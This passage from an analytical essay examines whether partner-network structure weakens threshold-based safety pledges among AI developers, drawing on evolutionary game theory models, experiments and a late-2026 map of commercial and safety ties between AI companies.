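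Antal and Scheuring's *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* gives some independent support. It covers two-player games in which players with higher payoffs reproduce more often and each newcomer replaces a random player. Where the payoffs favour a stable mix of two strategies, the time until chance eliminates one of them grows exponentially with population size, so a mix that would last practically forever among 300 players could end quickly among six. In these games, however, either strategy can win by chance. Mikkelsen and Bach think earlier work missed the effect largely because it focused mostly on two-player games, and two-player threshold games can't have a stable mixed state and stable universal defection at once.

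If chance is the cause, the length of the run also matters, because a mixed state that would collapse after a million rounds looks stable in a run of 100,000. Companies that reconsider a pledge a few times a year go through very few rounds, although each decision is a much bigger step than 0.0005.

### Clustering and effective population size

Chance variation is larger in small populations. If every player contributes with probability 0.8, the share contributing in a round typically differs from 80% by about 2 percentage points in a population of 300 and about 16 points in a population of six.

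Mikkelsen and Bach propose that clustering has the same effect as shrinking the population. They define a network's effective population size as the size of the fully mixed population that has the same critical ratio, with N and M unchanged. This has little to do with the quantity of the same name in genetics. A large ring with only short links behaved like a small, fully mixed population.

They then tried to predict the effective size from the network alone, with the formula

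L* = I / (1 + γ)

Here I is the number of a player's neighbours and neighbours' neighbours, and γ is the clustering coefficient, which ranges from 0 to 1.

In groups of seven, each player has six partners. On the ring, these are the three nearest players on each side, and their partners reach three places further in each direction, so I is 12. The clustering coefficient is 0.6, so L* is 12/1.6 = 7.5. On a random network, the six partners mostly have different partners from one another, so I is roughly 34, γ is close to zero, and L* is also roughly 34. Both networks have 300 players with six partners each, but the ring's effective size under the formula is less than a quarter of the random network's.

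This also suggests why random networks can match full mixing. With groups of seven, a player meets about 40 different people per round in a fully mixed population, about 34 on a random network, and only 12 on the ring. The main remaining difference between full mixing and a random network is that under full mixing, players meet new people every round.

The correlation between L* and the fitted effective size was 0.7. Mikkelsen and Bach claim too much when they conclude from this that their explanation of how structure influences cooperation is correct. L* accounts for about half of the variation in effective size, and the correlation is also consistent with explanations in which overlapping groups are harmful for a different reason. They are more cautious about the link between small populations and chance variation, which they say "seems plausible".

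### Fewer partners also means smaller groups

Every comparison between regular networks and full mixing keeps the group size N the same. That is good experimental practice, but in a real field the group size would change too. A developer that deals with three others instead of eleven is in a group of four instead of twelve, and smaller groups sustain cooperation at higher contribution costs.

Nöldeke and Peña also proved that in a one-shot game, where everyone decides once and at the same time, the average payoff in the mixed state falls as the group grows while the threshold stays fixed. An extra member adds a potential contributor but makes everyone else less inclined to contribute, and the second effect always outweighs the first. They present this as confirmation of the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 claim that larger groups do less to further their common interests.

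For a pledge that needs four signers at α = 0.2, the chance of success approaches about 55% as the number of developers grows, according to Nöldeke and Peña's formula for very large groups. The outcome is worse at α = 0.3, where the mixed state disappears once there are eight developers.

The effect is much stronger if the threshold grows with the group. The well-mixed formula, which De Jaegher also uses, gives these critical ratios.

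| Group size | Threshold fixed at two | Threshold of half the group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

The ratio never drops below about 0.37 when the threshold is fixed at two, but it keeps falling towards zero when the threshold is half the group. Nöldeke and Peña prove their results only for fixed thresholds, but they cite Palfrey and Rosenthal's earlier argument that mixed equilibria always disappear in large enough groups when the threshold is proportional to group size.

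Twelve developers that need six contributors can sustain cooperation as a single group only if α is below 0.24. If they instead act in groups of four, each of which needs two contributors and produces its own benefit, the limit is 0.44 before any loss from clustering. Clustering would have to cut that limit by nearly half before the developers did worse in the small groups than in the single group. It is unclear from Mikkelsen and Bach's simulations whether group size or clustering has the larger effect, although group size mattered more in their social networks.

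The group-size effect also calls for some caution, because it assumes that everyone knows everyone's costs and benefits. Nöldeke and Peña point to a model in which a task needs only one volunteer and players have private information about both. In that model, a larger group can make success more or less likely, and average payoffs rise. Companies do have private information about what a delay would cost them. Laboratory evidence also counts against Olson's broader claim. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* describes experiments with groups of up to 100 people, in which large groups provided a public good much as small ones did, even though each person's contribution made almost no difference.

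### Six developers are already a small population

In Mikkelsen and Bach's account, partner structure reduces stability by making a large population behave like a small one. Six frontier developers are already a small population, whatever their network, so removing the network would not make them as stable as 300 players.

Small populations can also discourage contributing for reasons other than chance. Souza, Pacheco and Santos (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games*, studied a threshold game without a network, in which contributors share the cost. With a population of 50 and a threshold of five, they compared groups of 10, 20 and 40. As the groups grew, contributing was advantageous over a narrower range of support, and beyond a certain group size it was never advantageous. Souza and colleagues attribute this to spite, an effect first noted by the biologist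 W. D. Hamilton, in which a player gains an advantage by harming others more than itself. *Dying to cooperate* describes a similar earlier result for stag hunts with many players, in which natural selection can reverse direction when the group is the whole population.

In the six-developer pledge, with four signers and a signing cost α of 0.2, each signer earns 0.8 and each free rider earns 1. A signer that considers what would happen if it withdrew stays, because the pledge would fail without it, but one that copies whoever earns more leaves, because the two free riders earn more. Since all six receive the same benefit, signers always earn α less than free riders, and imitators stop signing however low the cost is. Mikkelsen and Bach's updating rule gives the same result if the group is the whole population.

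Spite also weakens cooperation when groups are smaller than the population. A contributor gains no advantage over a non-contributor in its own group, since both receive the benefit. It can get ahead only of non-contributors in other groups, and a small population has fewer of them. In groups of four that need two contributors, contributing can yield a higher average payoff than not contributing only if α is below 0.44 in a very large population, 0.38 in a population of twelve and 0.30 in a population of six.

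Spite is a second possible reason for the low critical ratios that Mikkelsen and Bach found in small populations, and probably for those in clustered networks too, where players that compare payoffs often belong to the same groups. Bad luck can ruin a pledge between AI developers however carefully they reason, but spite only affects players that judge a choice by how well their rivals are doing. Companies in a race may judge choices this way, though a company that works out the consequences of its own withdrawal is not affected.

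Cooperation dies out among six imitators in one group, so partner structure cannot lower it but could raise it. In a ring, each of the six forms a group with its two neighbours. If a group needs two contributors and three adjacent developers contribute, three of the six groups succeed, and most of the benefit goes to the contributors. Their net payoff averages 0.58 per group, against 0.22 for the others, so an imitator that sees all six would now move towards contributing. The effective-size formula also favours the ring, though it may not be reliable at this scale, with L* at 4 for the ring and 2.5 when all six deal with one another. The example is fragile, because Mikkelsen and Bach found that groups of three behaved unlike larger ones and left them out of most of their analysis, but six developers with two partners each would form groups of that size.

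## When partner structure helps cooperation instead

Partner structure can help six imitators in a ring cooperate, and it also helps in many larger models. Much of the research on games on networks treats structure as an aid to cooperation. Mikkelsen and Bach found mostly the opposite, but they used one combination of benefit rule, updating rule and networks. Changing any of these can reverse the result, so the argument's fourth premise is much less general than it sounds.

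### When every contribution adds the same amount

In a linear public goods game, each contributor pays into a pool, which is multiplied by a factor f and shared equally among all group members. In a group of five with f = 4, a contribution of 1 becomes 4, and the contributor gets back 0.8, losing 0.2 regardless of how many others contribute.

Károlyi and Scheuring show in *Cooperation in public goods game does not require assortment* that contributing spreads in a well-mixed population only if f exceeds the group size. Otherwise everyone ends up free riding, so partner structure can't make the outcome worse. A threshold game, by contrast, has a mixed state in which contributors and free riders coexist, and partner structure can destroy it.

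Partner structure can help cooperation because players who copy their partners become like them. Contributors then share groups with other contributors and receive much of what the others produce. How much this helps depends on whose payoffs each player compares.

Suppose players stand in a long line and each forms a group with the players on either side, so each player belongs to three groups. Only players in the left half contribute. The table gives total payoffs near the boundary under a linear rule, with a contribution of 1 per group, and under a step rule that needs two contributors out of three.

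| Player | Contributors in its three groups | Linear rule | Step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last contributor | 3, 3, 2 | 8f/3 − 3 | 3r − 3c |
| Last contributor | 3, 2, 1 | 2f − 3 | 2r − 3c |
| First free rider | 2, 1, 0 | f | r |
| Second free rider | 1, 0, 0 | f/3 | 0 |

Under pairwise comparison, a common updating rule, a player compares its payoff with one partner's and tends to copy the partner if the partner earned more. At the boundary, the last contributor and the first free rider compare payoffs. Under the linear rule, the contributor earns more only if f is above 3, the same requirement as in a well-mixed population.

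Another common rule is death–birth updating. A random player is picked to drop its choice and copy one of its partners, and partners with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied. The player's own payoff doesn't matter. If the first free rider is picked, it copies either the last contributor or the second free rider, who has gained little from the contributors. Contributing now has the advantage if f is above 1.8, and the same is true if the last contributor is picked instead.

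Under the step rule, the block of contributors tends to grow if α is below 0.33 with pairwise comparison, or below 0.67 with death–birth updating. The critical ratio for the same game in a well-mixed population is 0.5, so the network hurts cooperation under pairwise comparison and helps it under death–birth updating. The example ignores chance and covers only one boundary, but it shows that a network's effect on cooperation can depend heavily on the updating rule, an assumption separate from the network itself.

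Pairwise comparison seems closer to how companies behave. For example, a developer might see a rival prosper with looser testing and loosen its own. Death–birth updating would fit a developer that threw out its policy, perhaps after a change of leadership, and chose a new one based only on how others were doing.

### Conditions for other networks

Wang and Su (2024), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, derived a condition for linear games on any network. Under pairwise comparison, selection favours contributing if

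f > τ / Υ

Both quantities depend only on the network. To find τ, one traces two partners' choices back through everyone they were copied from until the two lines meet. The longer this takes on average, the more likely it is that the partners differ and only one bears the cost of contributing. Υ measures how much more closely the members of a player's groups resemble that player than they resemble the partner it compares itself with. Under death–birth updating, the averages are over players two steps apart instead of direct partners.

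Wang and Su illustrate the condition with a star, in which one hub is linked to many players who have no other partners. Under death–birth updating, the outer players compete to be copied by the hub. Contributions to the hub's large group benefit all of them equally, so they give no outer player an advantage. But each outer player also has a group of two with the hub, and half of what it produces there comes back to it. That half must exceed what it contributes to both groups, so f/2 must exceed 2. Contributing is therefore favored when f is above 4, even if the hub's group is very large. On a square lattice with groups of nine, f must exceed about 5.79 under death–birth updating, compared with 9 in a well-mixed population.

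Wang and Su also varied clustering in networks of 100 players. More clustering made it easier for contributing to spread, but the effect was notable only under death–birth updating. Mikkelsen and Bach found the opposite in their threshold game, which suggests that the effect of clustering depends on other conditions.

The condition is weaker than it may sound. "Favours" here means that a lone contributor, placed at random among free riders, is more likely to take over the population than it would be if payoffs had no influence. With 100 players, any chance above 1% meets this standard. The condition also assumes weak selection, meaning that payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom.

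*Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues, 2026) applies the same standard to hypergraphs, networks whose links join whole groups instead of pairs. Each player belongs to a fixed number of groups, g. For linear games in groups of three under death–birth updating, the condition simplifies to a factor above 3g/(g+1). This bound is 2 if each player belongs to two groups and 2.25 if each belongs to three, and it approaches the well-mixed value of 3 as g grows. Structure helps because a contributor has, on average, one more contributing partner across its other groups than a free rider has.

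Their general condition for groups of three applies to any payoffs, including a step function. For a step function, selection favours a lone contributor when α is below the following limits.

| Contributors needed out of three | Well-mixed limit | Two groups per player |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Two | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Three | 0.17 | 0.40 |

Structure helps cooperation at every threshold, and most when all three must contribute. These limits are not comparable with the critical ratios given earlier, which concern whether established cooperation survives. A lone contributor's chance of taking over is also a poor measure for a pledge, since developers can recruit several signers before announcing the pledge. Still, the table rules out the explanation that structure helps cooperation in linear games and hurts it in threshold games.

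### When everyone in the group must contribute

In *Evolutionary dynamics of general group interactions in structured populations*, Li, Broom and colleagues (2016) studied threshold games on networks where every player has the same number of partners. They set the threshold at its maximum, so a group produces its benefit only if all its members contribute. They assumed a very large population, death–birth updating and weak selection.

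In a well-mixed population, the tipping point is the one De Jaegher's formula gives, α^(1/(N−1)). On the network, Li and colleagues found that it becomes

[ ((N−1)(N−2)^(N−2) α)^(1/(N−1)) − 1 ] / (N−3)

For groups of six, which means five partners each, the two formulas give these shares of contributors.

| α | Tipping point, well-mixed | Tipping point, network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
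| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | None: contributors die out |

Structure makes cooperation easier to reach when α is below about 0.43 and harder when it is above that. When α is 0.8 or higher, contributors on the network die out from any mixed starting point, whereas a large enough majority would take over in a well-mixed population. At the other extreme, if the benefit is more than 1,280 times the cost, contributors on the network take over however few there are at the start.

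Li and colleagues attribute the harmful effect to what happens at the edge of a cluster of contributors. Free riders surrounded by free riders earn nothing. A contributor next to them probably belongs to groups that each contain at least one free rider, so it contributes, gets nothing back and ends up with a negative payoff. When the cost of contributing is low, this loss is small compared with what contributors deeper in the cluster earn.

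For a unanimous pledge at α = 0.2, structure helps modestly, lowering the tipping point from 72% to 68%. Wang and Su point out that the approximation behind this method cannot capture clustering, which accounted for most of the harm to cooperation in Mikkelsen and Bach's comparison of regular networks.

### An intermediate threshold on a lattice

Most k-of-n pledges would need a majority of developers but not all of them. In *Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation*, Szolnoki and Perc (2010) tested the full range of thresholds on lattices of 10,000 to a million players. The benefit rule is a step function, and players update their strategies through a form of pairwise comparison with some random error. Half of the players contribute at the start.

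Cooperation was highest at intermediate thresholds, regardless of group size, on both square and triangular lattices. In Szolnoki and Perc's groups of 25, with α at about 0.07, a moderate number of contributors survived among a majority of free riders when a group needed two contributors. Almost everyone ended up contributing when it needed 17, but contributors died out within about 100 rounds when it needed 22.

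They explain this by dividing contributors into active ones, whose groups reach the threshold, and inactive ones, whose contributions are wasted. With a low threshold, nearly all contributors are active wherever they are, so they gain little from being near one another. With a very high threshold, nearly all are inactive, and free riders replace them. At intermediate thresholds, inactive contributors disappear quickly, but a few areas start with enough contributors by chance. These areas then expand, because a free rider that displaces a contributor at the edge risks pushing its own groups below the threshold.

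A threshold of 17 out of 25 is 68%, almost the same proportion as four out of six. Szolnoki and Perc did not run a well-mixed version, but the formula from the first section gives it a tipping point of about 53%. A well-mixed population that began with half its members contributing would fall just short of that and lose all cooperation. From the same start, the lattice became highly cooperative under pairwise comparison. With a threshold of 22 out of 25, the tipping point is about 74%, and cooperation would fail in both populations.

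This is probably the best case for structure in a threshold game, but it depends on a large population. A lattice of 160,000 players is almost certain to contain some areas with enough contributors, and contribution can spread from one of them to the rest. Six developers have no distant region where a cluster can form undisturbed. The result also comes from a game in which players give up very little to contribute, far less than the α of 0.2 in the six-developer example.

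### When contributors share the cost

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and each can shovel or wait. If the road is worth 1 to each driver and clearing it costs 0.4, two shovellers split the cost and earn 0.8 each. A lone shoveller earns 0.6 and the driver who waited earns 1. If neither shovels, both earn nothing. Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other, so a well-mixed population settles at a mix of shovelling and waiting.

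The biologists Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found in 2004 that placing players on a lattice often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game, although it promotes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Cooperation in structured populations*, an interactive tutorial by Hauert (2004), demonstrates the difference. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contributors survive by forming compact clusters, whose members earn enough from one another to offset their losses at the edges. In the snowdrift game, a player surrounded by contributors does better by not contributing, so free riders cut into the clusters and reduce them to thin, branching filaments, as simulations on Hauert's website, EvoLudo, show. When the cost of contributing is high, contributors go extinct, though some would survive in a well-mixed population. The result held for several lattice shapes, and whether players updated together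 or one at a time.

In a threshold game, clusters of contributors help groups reach the threshold but also lead them to overshoot it, which wastes contributions. Whether clustering helps on balance depends on how close the threshold is to the group size and how much contributors lose through the wasted contributions.

In *Collective Evolutionary Dynamics and Spatial Reciprocity under the N-Person Snowdrift Game*, Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2012) extended the game to groups of five, in which one shoveller is enough and all shovellers split the cost equally. They placed 1,000 players on a regular network with four partners each and used pairwise comparison. Here c is the cost of the whole job and b is the benefit each player receives, so c/b is not the same as α.

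The network increased contributions when c/b was below about 0.3 and reduced them when it was above. When c/b was 0.15, the well-mixed formula predicts that about half the players will contribute, but the networked population moved towards everyone contributing. When it was 0.35, the formula predicts about a third, but most runs on the network ended with nobody contributing. Below 0.3, isolated contributors disappeared first, and the rest formed clusters that could spread. Above 0.3, clusters of free riders did better.

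Santos (2012), one of the three, added thresholds of two, three and four in a doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action in Structured Populations*. The thesis helps to settle the disagreement between Mikkelsen and Bach and the abstract of *Dynamics of N-person snowdrift games in structured populations*, the paper they cite as support. On random networks where everyone has four partners, Santos found that the tipping point is lower than in a well-mixed population. With c/b at 0.6 and a threshold of two or three, a handful of contributors among 1,000 players was enough to pass it. But the critical ratio is also lower, most visibly with a threshold of two. Networks thus made cooperation easier to start at moderate costs but impossible at some higher costs where a well-mixed population could sustain it.

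The position of the first contributors also matters. Santos compared placing them at random with placing them in a connected cluster, at a c/b of 0.7. With random placement, contributing either declined from every starting level or had to pass a tipping point to spread. With a cluster, where every contributor began with at least one contributing partner, the tipping point disappeared at all four thresholds. Clustering has no equivalent in a well-mixed population, because its players have no fixed positions.

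The effect of uneven networks, where some players have many more partners than others, also varies with the game. The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) reports that unevenness promotes cooperation in two-player snowdrift games under several updating rules, but reduces it in two-player stag hunts if players always copy the partner who earned most. A unanimous pledge resembles a stag hunt, so the snowdrift result may not apply to it.

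The fourth premise therefore needs a condition on cost. In the models of Li et al. and Santos et al., structure helps cooperation when its cost is low and hurts it when its cost is high, although the two used different updating rules and opposite extremes of the threshold. The boundary is at an α of about 0.43 in one model and a c/b of about 0.3 in the other, and neither number should be applied to AI developers. But anyone arguing that structure lowers a pledge's chances has to address how much signing costs relative to what signers gain.

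### What people do on fixed networks

The models also assume that players copy whichever strategy earns more. Laboratory experiments have tested this assumption with people, mostly in games where benefits add up across partners.

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) placed 109 Yale students in virtual rings, with about eight people per session. In each of 50 rounds, participants could pay to benefit both neighbours or do nothing. The benefit to each neighbour was six times the cost per neighbour. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed, but declined when the experimenters shuffled positions every round. The difference in the second half was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.039).

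A second experiment, run online with 1,163 people, tested every combination of a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, 4 or 6 with 2, 4 or 6 neighbours. Theory predicts that cooperation lasts only if the ratio exceeds the number of neighbours. Over 15 rounds, cooperation stabilised in the three combinations that met this condition and kept falling in the other six. Contributors clustered only in those three combinations, where free riders no longer earned significantly more than contributors. This is good evidence that fixed partners can help people cooperate, and that having fewer of them helps.

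An earlier and larger experiment found no such effect. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, put 625 people on a lattice where everyone had four neighbours, and 604 on an uneven network where people had between two and 16. On both networks, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% over 51 rounds. When neighbours were shuffled in a later phase, cooperation started at that low level, which may partly reflect what the same people had learned in the earlier phase.

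Rand and colleagues attribute most earlier failures to ratios that were too low, but that doesn't explain the lattice game. By their own calculation, it had an effective ratio of 5.67 with four neighbours, so cooperation should have lasted. They object that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once. That is a fair reason for caution, but the game still appears to be a large exception to the condition.

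The two teams also differ on how people decide. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues showed participants their neighbours' payoffs and found that differences in payoff did not predict what people did next. People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. Neighbours' cooperation made little difference to people who had just defected. If people react to what their neighbours do and ignore what those neighbours earn, the third premise fails and the simulations lose much of their relevance.

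*Do people imitate when making decisions?* found more support for imitation. Groups of 16 people played a Prisoner's Dilemma on a small lattice for 50 rounds. In some groups, people saw their neighbours' payoffs, while in others they saw only their neighbours' choices. People who saw payoffs copied more successful neighbours, especially when the payoff gap was large. Seeing payoffs makes imitation possible, though it evidently doesn't always lead to it. Companies rarely see what their rivals gained from a safety measure, so even a developer inclined to imitate success would often lack the information to do so.

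Contributing also does not reliably spread from person to person. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* found that one person's generosity did not set off a cascade of contributions on fixed networks. The game was linear, however, and a threshold might produce a different result because it can make one person's contribution worth much more once others contribute.

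*NetworkGames* (2025) used language-model agents with assigned personalities instead of people. In two-player stag hunts and snowdrift games, the agents cooperated most on regular networks and less as random links replaced local ones. The paper speculates that high clustering protects groups of cooperators, which would again be the opposite of Mikkelsen and Bach's result. But two-player games leave out the difficulty of getting several contributors into the same group.

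The table compares the simulated and mathematical models.

| Model | Benefit rule | Updating rule | Effect of structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Su | Linear | Pairwise comparison, death–birth and others | Contributing can spread on almost all networks; clustering helps notably only under death–birth |
| Sheng and colleagues | Linear or curved | Death–birth | Helps, most when each player is in few groups |
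| Li and colleagues | Step; everyone must contribute | Death–birth | In groups of six, helps below α of about 0.43 and hurts above |
| Szolnoki and Perc | Step; all thresholds | Pairwise comparison | High cooperation at intermediate thresholds; no well-mixed run |
| Hauert | Two-player snowdrift | Copying partners who earn more | Often hurts |
| Santos and colleagues | Step at one; shared cost | Pairwise comparison | Helps below c/b of about 0.3, hurts above |
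| Santos | Step at one to four; shared cost | Pairwise comparison | On random networks, lowers both the tipping point and the critical ratio |
| Mikkelsen and Bach | Step; mostly a threshold of two | Gradual shift towards the better-paid choice | Local, clustered links hurt; random links often make no difference |

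## One count for the whole field, and what a partner is

In the threshold games on networks described so far, each group of neighbours has its own threshold, whereas a k-of-n pledge has one count for the whole field. Mikkelsen and Bach compare each group in their model to a party where some of the guests must help prepare the food. A network of 300 players then has 300 parties at once, and a shortage of cooks at one doesn't spoil dinner at another. A pledge is a single party with every developer on the guest list. The argument's second premise, that each developer's payoff comes from small groups made up of itself and its partners, is mostly wrong for a pledge.

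### Four signers on a ring

Suppose six developers, A to F, stand in a ring, with F next to A. Each forms a group with the developers on either side, so the groups are FAB, ABC, BCD, CDE, DEF and EFA. A group produces its benefit if at least two of its three members sign.

If A, B, D and E sign, every group has exactly two signers and all six groups succeed. If A, B, C and D sign, the field-wide count is again four, but DEF and EFA have only one signer each and fail. There are fifteen ways to choose four signers. In three of them, the two developers that stay out are opposite each other and no group fails. In six, they are next to each other and two groups fail. In the other six, one developer stands between them and one group fails.

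In all fifteen cases where exactly four of the six developers sign, a pledge that needs four signers succeeds and one that needs five fails. The pledge that needs five fails even when A, B, D and E sign and every local group has what it needs.

In both examples above, F stays out and four others sign. With local groups and a benefit r of 1, F receives 3 when A, B, D and E sign, because all three of its groups succeed. It receives only 1 when A, B, C and D sign. Under a pledge, F would receive the same amount in both cases.

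The incentives to sign also differ. Suppose A, B, C and D have signed, at a cost of 0.2 per group. If E signs too, DEF and EFA both succeed, so E gains 2 at a total cost of 0.6. All three of C's groups then have three signers, so C can leave without any of them failing. That leaves A, B, D and E, and no developer wants to change, because each signer is pivotal in all three of its groups and C and F are pivotal in none. Under a four-of-six pledge, E would have gained nothing by joining, and A, B, C and D would have stayed as they were. If the developers followed these local incentives while the pledge needed five, they would settle at four signatures, one too few.

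| Developers who sign | Local groups that succeed | Four-of-six pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | Fails |
| 2 | 0, 1 or 2 | Fails |
| 3 | 3 | Fails |
| 4 | 4, 5 or 6 | Succeeds |
| 5 or 6 | 6 | Succeeds |

The table shows that the argument's first two premises conflict. Under the first, the whole benefit arrives with the kth signature. Under the second, payoffs come from local groups, so half of the groups already succeed with three signers, and the total benefit rises in stages. Both premises can hold only if every developer is a partner of every other. Each group is then the whole field, so no partner structure remains to lower cooperation.

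A single count can also be more likely to succeed than all the local groups at once. If each developer signs independently with probability 0.8, at least four sign about 90% of the time, but all six local groups succeed only about 70% of the time. So a simulation in which cooperation fails in some neighbourhoods may describe a field where a pledge with one count would have worked.

### Payoffs, imitation and information

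Even if this is true, partners could still matter in another way, because "partner" can refer to several relationships. Two developers have a payoff tie if one's actions change the other's profit or risk. A developer has an imitation tie to those whose results it copies, and an information tie to those whose intentions it knows.

*Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods* (2007) distinguishes the "interaction graph", which determines who plays with whom, from the "replacement graph" or learning graph, which determines who competes with whom to be copied. Most earlier models had treated the two as identical. The paper keeps the interaction neighbourhood fixed, varies the size of the learning neighbourhood, and finds that a difference between them can raise cooperation. It uses a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, so the result may not extend to threshold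 games.

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) analyses two-player games in which benefits flow along one network and players copy one another along another. The cost of cooperating enters the calculation only through the copying network, but the benefit enters through both. The copying network must be connected, so that a choice can spread from any player to any other, while the interaction network can consist of separate pieces. *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities* (2024) covers games with more than two players. It sets the copying network directly, and the pattern of interactions emerges from the rest of the model.

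In Mikkelsen and Bach's model, payoff ties and imitation ties link the same players. A player compares the earnings of everyone it met in its groups, and these players are the same ones whose choices affected its own earnings. On the ring of six, A meets B, C, E and F but not D. The model has no information ties, because no player knows what another intends.

Every developer shares the benefit of a pledge, so payoff ties connect the whole field, but each developer might watch and copy only a few others. Would having so few imitation ties make the pledge more fragile?

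Under simple imitation, it would do the opposite. Because free riders always earn more than signers, an imitator never starts signing, and a signer leaves once it notices a developer that stayed out. Suppose A, B, C and D have signed a four-of-six pledge. If everyone watches everyone, all four have a reason to leave. If each watches only its two neighbours, A sees F and D sees E, but B and C see only signers and so have no reason to leave.

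Having few developers to copy thus slows the loss of signers, though it doesn't save this pledge, which falls below four signers as soon as A or D leaves. The most obvious defense of the argument still fails, because sparse imitation ties don't make imitators any less likely to keep signing if the benefit depends on one count.

Information ties could still matter, because a developer's decision to sign depends on what it expects the others to do. None of the simulations in which network structure lowered cooperation tested the effect of information ties.

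### Who is tied to whom in late 2026

The public knows most about Anthropic's commercial ties, because the company had to disclose many of them before its stock market listing. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it in the following weeks.

Two of Anthropic's largest outside shareholders, Amazon and Google, also develop AI. Anthropic expected them to hold 14.7% and 13.7% of the company after the offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Their shares generally carry no votes, and a company controlled by Anthropic's founders was to hold 50.1% of the voting power. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, which does not match the projected 14.7%. The two figures may be calculated differently.

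Rijo reports that Google can also make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic conditional on revenue targets. A slowdown that reduced Anthropic's revenue might then reduce its funding too. This is a payoff tie, but unlike the ties in the network models, it isn't symmetrical. Google's stake makes its wealth depend on Anthropic's success, and the funding terms give Google influence over Anthropic's finances. Neither gives Anthropic a similar stake in Google or similar influence over Google's finances.

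The supply contracts are much larger than one might guess from the equity stakes. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing power and infrastructure in the October filing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amended filing put Anthropic's compute commitments at $895.4 billion. The lower figure probably covers a narrower category. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, so the larger figure equals about thirteen years of revenue at that rate.

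Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with the other companies' filings during the year. They counted eighteen ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, counting Google's shareholding and cloud contract separately. Both sides named the tie in only four cases: Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Nvidia's 2026 filings did not name Anthropic, although Anthropic named Nvidia. Akamai disclosed a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic that does not appear in the prospectus.

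A map of ties based on one company's filings will therefore miss some. It will also make Anthropic look more central than it is, because OpenAI has not gone public and doesn't have to publish a prospectus. OpenAI's best-known commercial tie is to Microsoft, which first invested in it in 2019. Anthropic's tie to SpaceX is still striking, because SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, a direct rival.

Developers also have ties specifically for safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. The Forum's *Membership*, as of mid-2025, lists those four plus Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024. The Forum's list of announcements shows no later members. The Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and published a progress update on it in February 2026. The agreement is an information tie only in a loose sense, because it covers threats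 and vulnerabilities. A company can learn about an attack on a rival's model without learning whether the rival would sign a pledge.

Also in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published the results.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that these three companies, a smaller group, have a more ambitious plan. They want to set up a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that they based the plan on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would write rules on how companies test models before release, how they report safety incidents and who qualifies as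 an outside auditor. Nobody has said how it would enforce them.

The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, had just accused the leading US labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. As the head of a smaller competitor, Gomez has an interest in saying so, but the worry about who gets to take part is reasonable. 李 (2026) reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the plan's first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-source models, though their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough.

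The US government is the other main partner. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already runs some tests of frontier models. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. 李 reports that some of the people planning the new standards body doubt that CAISI has enough resources for the work, and that how the two will divide the work is not settled.

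In early December, the six companies that had signed the White House accord agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

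| Tie | Companies involved | Kind of tie |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Amazon and Google hold shares in Anthropic | Payoff |
| Cloud, chips and hosting | Anthropic with Amazon, Google, SpaceX, Nvidia, Broadcom and others | Payoff |
| Exchange of evaluations | Anthropic and OpenAI | Information, and some payoff |
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Information about threats |
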